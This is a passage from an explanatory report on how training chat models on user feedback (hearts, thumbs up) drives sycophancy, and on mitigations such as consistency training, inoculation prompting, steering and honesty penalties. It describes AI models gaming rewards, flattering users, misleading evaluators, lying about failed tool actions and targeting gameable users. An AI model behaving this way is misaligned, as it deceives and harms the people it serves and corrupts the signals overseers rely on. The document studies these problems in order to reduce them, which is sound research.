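Meta's experiment with heart reactions kept its objectives separate in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a chat model trained on three tasks, each with its own reward model and prompts. The helpfulness and safety rewards, both trained on annotators' comparisons, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third reward predicted these "Love" reactions on prompts from real users, and the researchers gave it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model produced four replies to each prompt, and training moved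 it towards the one that the task's reward ranked highest. The researchers then tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
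| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Moving from the lower weight to the higher one tripled the gain in reactions but quadrupled the loss of helpfulness, from about 4% to 16%. Safety got slightly worse at both weights. The researchers recommend the lower weight as a healthy balance.

The rise in "bye" is a small, clear example of feedback gaming. Users tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The reward model learned this association, and the chat model learned to say goodbye. In the worst examples, the model repeatedly answered gibberish by wishing the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because questions prolong a conversation and users usually leave a heart when it ends.

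Meta's researchers report visible reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the score without doing what the score stands for, at a weight of 0.3 but none at 0.1. That depends on the threshold for "visible", since the share of replies containing "bye" had already almost tripled at 0.1. The lower weight removed the repetition that a person notices when reading transcripts, but the underlying shift was present at both weights. This is what one would expect from the formula for the odds of flattery, in which a small reward gap still has a small effect.

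The table also doesn't show whether the model misled anyone. The helpfulness score comes from the same kind of reward model that the chat model was trained on, so it measures how well the model scored on that reward, which is not quite the same as helping users. Nobody tested for deception or harm to vulnerable users, even though the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where such tests would be most useful. The researchers also found that their love reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and concluded that it was probably only good for improving tone and style. Any pressure towards truth had to come from the other two rewards, which were applied to other prompts.

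The 9.7% gain at the lower weight is also uncertain. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, and the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. A company that keeps the weight on user feedback low to be safe may struggle to show any benefit from using it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind of balance involved an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI began rolling it out on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

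OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

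That is the mixed reward with *w* set too high. Changes that are harmless one at a time can also combine to make flattery score higher than candour. In the invented scores for ordinary users, the weight is 0.25 and the threshold is 1/3. If the weight rises to 0.30, candour still scores higher. Candour also stays ahead if a better memory lets the model tailor its compliments and ordinary users then score flattery at 1.0 instead of 0.9, because the threshold falls only to 0.286. With both changes, the weight of 0.30 exceeds the threshold of 0.286 and the model flatters everyone, which no test of either change alone would have predicted.

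The update passed most of the checks that stood between it and the public:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, the people who got the new model seemed to like it.
- Expert testers spent time talking to it. Some said that it felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style.

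OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial could hardly have produced a different result, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the signal OpenAI had just added to the reward. The trial was therefore partly measuring the approval that the model had been trained to win.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames "too much" attention to short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. The later, fuller account adds that OpenAI would test for sycophancy before each release, and would let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a release even when trials with users went well. These changes to the release process are sensible, but they act on the finished model and don't change what the thumbs-up signal rewards. Neither statement gives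 the signal's weight before or after the changes.

It is still unclear how much user feedback contributed to the episode. OpenAI's explanation, published a week after the release, was an early and hedged assessment, and the company published no comparison of the model with and without the new signal. It also thought memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases. Still, its account is the clearest report from a large company that adding user feedback to an annotator-style reward in live use went wrong in the way the theory predicts. OpenAI also made better use of users' reactions, which were among the signals it was monitoring that weekend when it decided to withdraw the model.

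### Using user signals only to rank candidate replies

Another team at Meta gave user feedback a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the team's models, from January 2024 to April 2025, for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' comparisons. Other models predicted user signals, and the team tried five: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written comments.

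Because of the four biases described earlier, the team decided not to use these predictions as a direct target for reinforcement learning. It kept two of the predictions, continuing and thumbs up, for rejection sampling. A model writes several candidate replies to a real user's message, a reward model scores them, and the best one goes into the training data if its score passes a threshold. The user-signal models only contributed extra scores for ranking the replies.

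Ranking replies and picking the winners is a form of optimisation, even though it can only choose from what an existing model already produces and so can't push the model towards an extreme that no one has seen. Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the best of *N* replies increases any trait that is overrepresented among the highest scorers, and more so as *N* grows. Suppose that one reply in ten is flattering and the flattering ones always score highest. The best of four is then flattering 34% of the time. If training on those winners made the next model flatter 34% of the time, the best of four from that model would be flattering 81% of the time. This is an upper bound, since user signals were only one part of the score at Meta. But it shows that restricting the choice to an existing model's replies can slow a drift over 15 versions without stopping it.

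The researchers routinely measured how often their reward models scored a new version's reply above its predecessor's. Successful versions won between 50 and 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on messages from real users, which looked like the largest advance yet, but only 43.7% on internal test conversations. In a week-long test on live users, the number who engaged barely changed (+0.05%), and those who did engage did so 2.9% less. The model had also started to overuse emojis. Training had pushed it towards replies that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

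From then on the team treated a very high win rate as a warning. The paper's discussion of the failure gives a ceiling of 65% and an ideal of 60%, but its discussion of user signals gives a ceiling of 70%. The next three versions stayed within the 65% limit, and engagement rose again. Like a KL penalty, the ceiling limits how much a single update can change the model.

None of this shows that the team prevented manipulation, because the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also judged each version by engagement, and seven of the eight it released after launch improved on the previous one. *A* and *U* measured nearly the same thing. The team found that its predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation correlated highly with the preference model's scores. If annotators also prefer the flattering reply, *a* is negative, and training will favour that reply however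 low the weight on user feedback is.

The failure of version 12 also came to light because engagement dropped. If the model had found a manipulative habit that raised engagement, the habit would have counted as progress in the live trial. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that Meta classed as preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. This could mean that the characters became friendlier and lectured less, or that they became less willing to tell a user something unwelcome. The paper's main response measures, which cover things like emojis, refusals and tone, include none for sycophancy or deception.

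Annotators' judgements of what is engaging were also inconsistent. In one check, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Reward models trained on these judgements predicted the verdict of a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, hardly better than the 59% of a model without this training. Their accuracy rose to 71 to 73% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. A preference model can average out much of this noise, as Meta's did, but annotators often reach no firm verdict that could be weighed against users' reactions.

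### When annotators prefer the flattering reply

Even if a developer avoids Meta's choice and asks annotators which reply is more accurate or better for the user, annotators can get this wrong. In the 2024 study by Wen and others, models learned to mislead human evaluators on factual questions and programming tasks. An annotator who can't check a program line by line has to judge it by how convincing it looks, so the model learns to write programs that look convincing.

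Annotators' preference for sycophancy is harder to explain, since they aren't the ones being flattered. Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations. An annotator may favour the reply that seems kinder to the user without sharing the user's opinion, or may share the user's mistaken belief and prefer the reply that confirms it. They also cite earlier evidence that annotators prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

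Their analysis then traces how annotators' choices affect the trained model. When the user states something false in a prompt, the reward model can learn whether to favour agreement or correction only from comparisons between a reply that agrees and one that corrects. The standard method converts each win rate *P* into log-odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), and the outcome depends on the average of these over all such pairs, not on how often each side wins. If the average favours agreement, so does the mean reward, and light optimisation makes the model more sycophantic.

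The distinction between wins and log-odds has an unpleasant consequence. Imagine one reply that corrects the user and ten that agree. Against nine of the ten, annotators choose the correction 60% of the time. The tenth is so charmingly worded that 99% of annotators choose it over the correction. Across all the comparisons, annotators prefer the correction 54% of the time, and a developer reading that figure would think *A* was safely on the side of truth. But nine mild defeats contribute −0.41 each and the one triumph contributes +4.60, so the average is about +0.09. The reward favours agreement. Stronger optimisation makes this worse, because it concentrates on the highest-scoring replies, and the highest-scoring reply is the charming one. (The reverse can happen too, when annotators mildly prefer most agreeing replies and strongly reject a few.)

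To measure how often reward models favour agreement with the user, the researchers took factual questions from public test sets and added a false hint from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of the wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

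The reward favoured correction on most questions, so annotator preferences usually counteract users' preference for being told they're right. On a third or more of the questions, though, the reward also favoured agreement, and adding user feedback at any weight makes the problem worse there. The test used open reward models, trivia-style questions and replies written for the purpose, and a company's own reward model may be better at facts. But reward models probably favour agreement at least as much on personal questions, such as those about someone's marriage, as they do on trivia.

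In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude models, using software that summarised and classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit what they care about. In some conversations, the model confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote every message of a courtship, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them, and users appeared to send the messages as written. Some who had sent such messages later regretted it and said that it hadn't been them speaking.

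Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, the potential for seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than the baseline, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Williams and colleagues built their simulated users so that a small group approves of replies that may harm them, and this pattern also appears, at least faintly, in a real product.

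Sharma and colleagues also used synthetic prompts to test a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, the kind of model a developer would rely on for *A*. It sometimes preferred the reply with more disempowerment potential. If that is typical, the margin *a* shrinks or changes sign in the conversations where *u* is large, and a weight that looks safe on average isn't safe in those conversations.

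The study measures only potential effects, because a transcript rarely shows what a person went on to believe or do. Users who leave feedback also aren't a random sample. The researchers acknowledge that a high rating for a scripted message may reflect a settled wish to delegate, and it's debatable whether a developer should override that wish. This explanation is less convincing in cases where people said they regretted delegating.

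### What a model can't know about an annotator

A good argument for annotator preferences is that, even though annotators are fallible, a model can seldom tailor a trick to the particular annotator who will judge it, as it can with a user. Williams and colleagues infer from this that annotators should be harder to game than users, and that the effects Wen and others found with real people, if anything, underestimate what user feedback would produce.

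When *w* is zero, a gameable user's approval adds nothing to the reward, so the model has no incentive to pick out people who respond to harmful validation. It can still learn whatever annotators as a group reward by mistake, but that will show up across many conversations, where ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it. An annotator reading the exchange in which a chatbot urges a man in recovery to take "a small hit" would presumably mark it down, whatever the man himself thought of it. When *w* is above zero, the user's approval counts again, and annotators' ratings weaken the incentive to target such users but don't remove it.

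The protection also has gaps that depend on how a company runs its annotation. Even an anonymous annotator sees what the user believes. If annotators tend to side with the user, the model learns to infer the user's opinions and echo them, which indirectly tailors its answers to the individual. An annotator who sees only what the user saw will believe the model's false claim to have booked the restaurant, and can penalise the lie only if the tool's error message is shown.

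A third gap arises when annotators rate the model while chatting with it. Williams and colleagues give the collection of HH-RLHF as their example. It is also one of the two datasets they used against feedback gaming, so a model could, to some extent, have gamed the people who produced it. For *CharacterFlywheel*, some of Meta's annotators rated replies in their own live chats, while others judged recorded conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards than independent annotators do. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, though the experiment would be cheap. Half the annotators would rate their own conversations and half would rate someone else's. Researchers could then train a reward model on each set and compare how often the two favour agreement with a false claim.

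## Training the model directly against the behaviour

A developer can also leave the user reward as it is and change what the model learns from it. One option is to train the model separately to maintain its position when a user is wrong. Another is to alter the instructions or the internal activations during training, so that the model can fit flattering examples without learning to flatter by default. Neither requires users or annotators to judge better than they do now. But researchers have tested these methods mostly on fixed datasets and finished models, whereas a feedback loop rewards flattery again in every round.

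### Synthetic examples of disagreement

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. Larger size and instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, both made the models defer more to users' opinions. Models even agreed with false sums when the user did, although they otherwise identified the sums as wrong.

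One remedy starts with public language tasks with known answers. The developer adds a user's opinion to each question and fine-tunes the model to give the correct answer whatever the opinion is. The opinion carries no information about the answer, so the model can do well by ignoring it.

Training against sycophancy can have only a small effect on harder material. *BrokenMath* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems, nine tenths of which targeted sycophancy. The model's sycophancy rate fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%, though its score for useful performance rose from 33.4% to 37.9%. A likely reason is that a model can't object to a flawed theorem until it has found the flaw.

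Both studies tested the model after the corrective training but did not then train it on user feedback. The examples also come from the developer rather than the product. The safety data that Williams and colleagues mixed in did not protect gameable users, and training a model to disagree about sums might not protect them either.

### Consistency training

Synthetic data of this kind needs a correct answer for every question. Consistency training uses the model's own answer instead. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind study, trained models to respond to a question with an opinion attached as they would to the bare question. An invented pair might look like this:

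| | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Which has the larger area? (A) Greenland (B) Australia |
| Prompt with an opinion | I'm fairly sure it's Greenland, but what do you think? Which has the larger area? (A) Greenland (B) Australia |
| Model's answer to the clean prompt | (B) Australia |

The training then takes three steps.

1. The current model answers the clean prompt. Here it picks B.
2. The developer attaches that answer to the prompt with the opinion.
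3. The developer fine-tunes the model to produce the answer in its new place, by minimising the sum of −ln *p* over the words of the answer, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the opinion.

If the opinion has lowered the probability of "B" to 0.4, that part of the loss is 0.92. Once training has raised the probability to 0.95, it falls to 0.05, and the model has little left to learn from this pair.

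This version, called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the model's output. Irpan and colleagues added a second version, activation consistency training (ACT), which works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. ACT penalises the squared distance between the activations on the two prompts. The comparison covers only the text both prompts share at the end, here the question and its options, because training on every position was unstable.

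The researchers tested both versions on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with and without the user suggesting a wrong answer.

| Model | Resisted the wrong suggestion: before / BCT / ACT | Accuracy with no suggestion: before / BCT / ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% / 62% / 64% | 61% / 62% / 59% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% / 80% / 82% | 77% / 79% / 78% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% / 74% / 73% | 66% / 66% / 67% |
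| Gemma 3 27B | 68% / 80% / 80% | 81% / 82% / 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% / 89% / 87% | 90% / 89% / 88% |

The open Gemma models gained 10 to 15 points with little loss of accuracy. Gemini, the strongest of the five, had less room to improve and gained at most 3 points. The target answers have to be fresh, though. When the researchers used old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini's accuracy dropped from 90% to 66%.

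Irpan and colleagues used BCT against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test, the attacks' success rate against Gemini fell from 68% to 3%, but on a set of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, the share it answered fell from 98% to 73%. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests would fix this. They did not train any of the models on user feedback afterwards.

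Consistency training also assumes that the answer to the clean prompt is good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it isn't. They first made open models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on maths exchanges in which the user was always right and the model always confirmed it. Consistency training then made the models agree with wrong answers more often, by 18.8 percentage points with ACT and 10.0 with BCT, although the BCT increase could be due to chance. The clean answers were already sycophantic, so training spread the sycophancy. In Llama models that had already been through RLHF, consistency training had almost no effect on sycophancy on average.

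After several rounds of training on user feedback, a model may flatter even people who have stated no opinion, which would make it more like Africa and Mani's sycophantic models than Google DeepMind's ordinary ones. A developer could take the clean answers from the version before feedback training, but those answers would become outdated as the model improved.

### When the user is right

If the Greenland pair were reversed, so that the model wrongly believed Greenland was larger and the user suggested Australia, the same procedure would train the model to reject a correct hint.

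Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that this happens in practice. They trained two small open models, one Gemma and one Llama, with BCT, ACT and two newer variants. Before training, each model followed hints on more than half of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, whether the hint was right or wrong. After training, it followed both kinds of hint far less, and the two declines differed by at most 7 percentage points. Using the true answers to choose BCT's targets did not help, because it made the models less resistant to wrong hints as well as right ones.

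A model should give a bare hint more weight when it is less sure of its own answer. Suppose a question has four options, users' hints are right 70% of the time, and wrong hints are spread evenly over the other options. A model that considers all four options equally likely should follow the hint, which raises its chance of being right from 25% to 70%. A model that is 95% sure of a different answer should keep that answer but lower its confidence to 86%. Consistency training pushes both models towards ignoring the hint.

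Some developers may accept that loss, since a hint without reasons is weak evidence. It is worse if the model also stops responding to strong evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two kinds of follow-up message. When a model's first answer was right, the user pressed a wrong one without giving a reason, and when the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with supporting evidence.

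In one study, researchers trained four open models on pairs of replies to resist pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when it saw the evidence. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made the model better at both resisting pressure and correcting mistakes. Training the models on both skills together helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two skills still did not both improve. Part of the reason may be that the two behaviours rely on many of the same neurons. On one dataset, they shared 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in each.

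Other studies find the same trade-off. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27 to 47% of users' valid suggestions, while models trained with a reinforcement-learning method that rewards careful reasoning accepted 65 to 80%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared models by default and with prompts or steering meant to reduce sycophancy. Models that deferred less to the user also tended to revise less in response to other information (a correlation of 0.90 among open models).

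All of these tests count changed answers, so they would miss a model that had become curt or that withheld deserved encouragement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that mitigation should not remove supportive behaviour. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that training models to be warmer can make them less reliable and more sycophantic. This suggests that warmth and agreement are linked, but it does not show how much colder a model becomes when a developer trains it to agree less.

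### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the flattering examples but changes the prompts that precede them. Suppose a user gave a thumbs up to lavish praise for a weak essay. Ordinary training would teach the model to praise weak essays. With inoculation, the developer adds an instruction to the prompt before training, such as "Praise this essay whatever its quality". Because the praise now follows an instruction, training is less likely to change how the model treats essays in general. The developer leaves the instruction out at release.

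*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Gemma 2B, using maths exchanges like those in Africa and Mani's experiment. Ordinary fine-tuning on these exchanges taught the model to confirm wrong answers as well as right ones. Most instructions that told the model the user was right, or told it to behave as if the user was right, reduced this tendency on both the trained task and others. Most of these instructions also slightly lowered accuracy on the trained task.

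The instruction's wording matters a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. The researchers suggest choosing instructions that elicit the most sycophancy from the untrained model, but the correlation between the sycophancy an instruction elicited and the protection it gave was only 0.57.

Instructions to praise the user reduced the model's praise but mostly left its false agreement unchanged or increased it. A developer therefore has to name the behaviour in advance, which is a serious weakness for anyone worried about displaced behaviour. An instruction to claim that bookings succeeded might protect against false confirmations, but probably not against the model talking the user out of going.

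Recontextualisation changes the replies as well as the instructions. Irpan and colleagues describe it as having the model write replies under a prompt that encourages good behaviour, then training it on those replies under a prompt that asks for bad behaviour. In the essay example, the model would write under "Give candid criticism" and train under "Flatter the author". BCT is a mild form of this, in which the model writes under the clean prompt and trains under the opinionated one.

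Wichers and colleagues trained on fixed demonstrations. They report that Azarbal and others applied a similar technique to online reinforcement learning, which is closer to training on user feedback because the model learns from its own new replies. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), inoculation is already in use in frontier deployments. But Wichers and colleagues also saw early signs, in two of their settings, that the protection weakens as training goes on, which would be a problem for a company that trains on user feedback every week.

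Inoculation can also hide behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which inoculation is meant to prevent. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on such code under the inoculating instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", but the resulting models still misbehaved under several system prompts, including a benign one. In a model trained on user feedback, the trigger might be a stored memory in which a user asks for constant reassurance.

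Adding consistency training to inoculation seems to help. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) inoculated three models while training them on harmful data. They then used BCT to teach each model to answer as usual even when the inoculation instruction was restored. Misbehaviour fell to almost nothing under that instruction, and also fell under paraphrased and indirect versions of it. The data concerned general misbehaviour, not flattery that users had rewarded.

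### Supplying the trait from outside

Preventative steering does with activations what inoculation does with words. It relies on persona vectors, which Chen and others introduced in work from Anthropic in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method, which starts from a plain description of a trait such as sycophancy. The developer collects activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

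v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

Adding a multiple of the vector *v* to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. A developer can subtract the vector from a finished model's activations, or add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

A simple example shows the logic of the second option. Suppose that fitting the flattering examples requires activations 3 units further along the sycophancy vector. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's weights until they supply those 3 units. If the developer adds the 3 units during training instead, the weights have nothing to learn in that direction, and the model returns to its old behaviour when the developer removes the vector. The amount has to be about right. If the developer adds 5 units, the weights learn to supply −2, and the released model is less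 agreeable than it was before training.

In a feedback loop, the required amount of steering would change from round to round as the model and its users changed. The developer would also have to turn the vector off while the model talks to users, or the users would receive the flattery that the method is meant to prevent. Each update would then be slightly inaccurate, because the model that wrote the replies would differ from the steered model being trained.

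There is more evidence on steering models after training. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) compared several methods on 50 scenarios, scoring each for sycophancy (lower is better). Persona vectors scored 0.43, and the best-performing written instruction scored 0.33. Scores varied widely between scenarios, so the gap is uncertain, but persona vectors showed no advantage over written instructions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for ready-made roles can work about as well as steering aimed directly at sycophancy, though it did not test Anthropic's trait vectors. Neither comparison shows whether adding the vector during training would keep a model honest while users kept rewarding flattery.

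### Manipulation without a stated opinion

Most of these experiments measure whether a model gives way to an opinion or a wrong answer. Only one of the four settings in Williams and colleagues' experiment, the political questions, fits that description. When a model lies about a failed booking, the user has no opinion on whether the tool worked, so there is nothing to delete from the prompt. The two prompts in a consistency pair would be identical, and the lie would pass as consistent. When a model leaves out the drawbacks of skipping a medicine, every sentence may be true, so a test that scores answers as right or wrong could miss the omission.

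Direct training is more promising in the therapy-like setting, because there the model's behaviour depended on the user's stored memory. A developer could train the model to give the trusting version of Mateo, the restaurant owner, the same advice it gives the independent version. This would directly counter the targeting, if the developer knew which details in a memory mattered. It would also remove some personalisation that people want, since someone who has asked for gentle wording may have a good reason.

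Selective warmth is even harder to train against, because a model could give everyone the same facts but show affection only to users who rely on it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that a single sycophancy score hides such differences, and that different forms of sycophancy may not respond to the same fix. The maths experiment with inoculation is a small example, since praise and false agreement did not change together.

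Even if a fix reaches the right behaviour, the next round of training on feedback can undo it. In the earlier invented example of mixed rewards, one training run multiplied the odds of flattering a gameable user by about 20, raising the rate from 10% to 69%. If corrective training first cut the rate to 1%, the same run would bring it back to 17%, and a second run would raise it to 80%. A tenfold reduction would therefore delay the behaviour's return by less than one run.

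In the closest real test of whether the correction lasts, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their corrected models for another 125 steps on ordinary instructions, and all of them followed users' hints more often afterwards. The original model did too, and after subtracting its increase, the researchers found no clear relapse. But user feedback sometimes rewards a model for agreeing, which ordinary instructions don't. A developer could repeat the corrective training after every round of training on user feedback, but the two kinds of training would then work against each other.

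## Putting honesty terms and constraints in the reward

A developer can add an honesty term to the reward instead of alternating user feedback with corrective training. The term rewards truthful replies or penalises deceptive ones in the same update that rewards user approval. Lying then no longer increases the model's reward, provided that the developer can detect it. An easier option is to leave the reward unchanged and tell the model to be truthful.

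### Instructing the model to be truthful

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience while instructing them to remain truthful. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

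GPT-4o, acting as a judge, looked for harmful content before and after training. With text feedback, the shares of texts it flagged were:

| Behaviour | Qwen: before / after | Llama: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% / 1.3% | 2.3% / 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% / 7.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% / 29.9% | 23.0% / 25.0% |
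| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% / 4.8% | 7.8% / 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% / 1.9% | 1.0% / 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose despite the instruction. Most of the rises are small in absolute terms, but the paper's headline figures make them look larger. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is the relative increase in Llama's rate, from 2.3% to 2.6%. The 6.3% comes from a different training method, and it measures how far above 50% the trained model's pitches scored in comparisons with the untrained model's, not actual sales. The election figures in the abstract also combine two different models. Only the social media figures come from the same model and training method. After text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons and its rate of disinformation nearly tripled.

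El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar attributes instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, misrepresentation by an average of 18% relative to its starting rate and populism by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The gain in approval carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

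The experiment compares models before and after training, so it can't show how much worse the results would have been without the instruction. Inoculation prompting suggests a further risk, which El and Zou did not test. If asking for bad behaviour during training keeps a model from adopting it as a default, rewarding false claims under an instruction to be truthful may teach the model to disregard that instruction.

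### Penalties and constraints

Changing the reward is a stronger measure. Let *U* be the reward from user feedback, and let *D* be 1 when a detector flags a reply as deceptive and 0 when it doesn't. With a *penalty*, training maximises the average of

U − λD,

where λ is a price for deception that the developer fixes in advance. With a *constraint*, training maximises the average of *U* while keeping the share of honest replies above a floor. The developer chooses the floor and the training procedure finds the price.

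*Safe RLHF* (2023) is the usual model for the constrained approach, although it limits harmfulness, not dishonesty. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then alternates between updating the chat model and updating λ, using a moving average of recent harm scores. A developer who wanted to limit deception would replace the harm scores with deception scores. A simple version of the update is

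new λ = max(0, old λ + η · (share of replies flagged − share allowed)),

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose that the floor is 98%, so that the allowed share is 0.02, and that η is 10. If the detector flags 12% of replies, λ rises by 1. If it flags 1%, λ falls by 0.1, and it goes on falling until it reaches zero or dishonesty increases.

With a constrained method, the developer doesn't have to guess the right penalty weight λ. If users value flattery twice as much as the developer assumed, a fixed λ may be too low, but the constrained method keeps raising λ until the share of flagged replies comes down.

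A model can meet a floor on average honesty while still deceiving a small group of users. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and the model is dishonest in half of its conversations with them but always honest with everyone else. Average honesty is then 99%, so the model meets a 98% floor even if the detector is perfect. λ falls to zero, and the honesty term disappears from the reward. The model could then deceive gameable users in every conversation and still meet the floor, because average honesty would be 98%.

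*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the limit on the average as a relaxation of a stricter limit on each reply. It also allows negative costs, so an unusually safe reply can offset a harmful one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that *Safe RLHF* does not formally guarantee that the trained model stays within its limit, and develops a method with a probabilistic guarantee. But a guarantee about the average would not help in this example, where the average is already within the limit.

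A developer could set a separate floor for each group of users. The gameable group, at 50%, would immediately fail a floor of 98%, and λ for that group would rise. But the developer would have to know which users belong to it. A fixed penalty doesn't require this, because it applies to every deceptive reply that the detector flags, regardless of the average. The fixed penalty is cruder, but it is therefore better for protecting a small minority if it is large enough.

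### How high the price must be

The necessary price depends on the detector. Let *g* be the extra reward that deception earns, *t* the share of deceptive replies that the detector flags, and *f* the share of honest replies that it flags by mistake. Honesty earns more than deception when

λ > g/(t − f).

Suppose deception adds 0.6 to the reward, as validating a gameable user does in the invented example at the start, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If it catches 90% of outright lies, λ must exceed 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71. If it catches only 10% of misleading omissions, λ must exceed 0.6/0.05, or 12. If it flags omissions no more often than honest replies, no value of λ is high enough.

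The next table adds a fourth kind of reply, a vague non-answer that users like less than an honest reply but that the detector never flags.

| Reply | Extra approval | Chance of a flag | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 5% | 0 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| Outright lie | 0.6 | 90% | 0.6 | −0.30 | −11.10 |
| Misleading omission | 0.6 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.50 | −0.70 |
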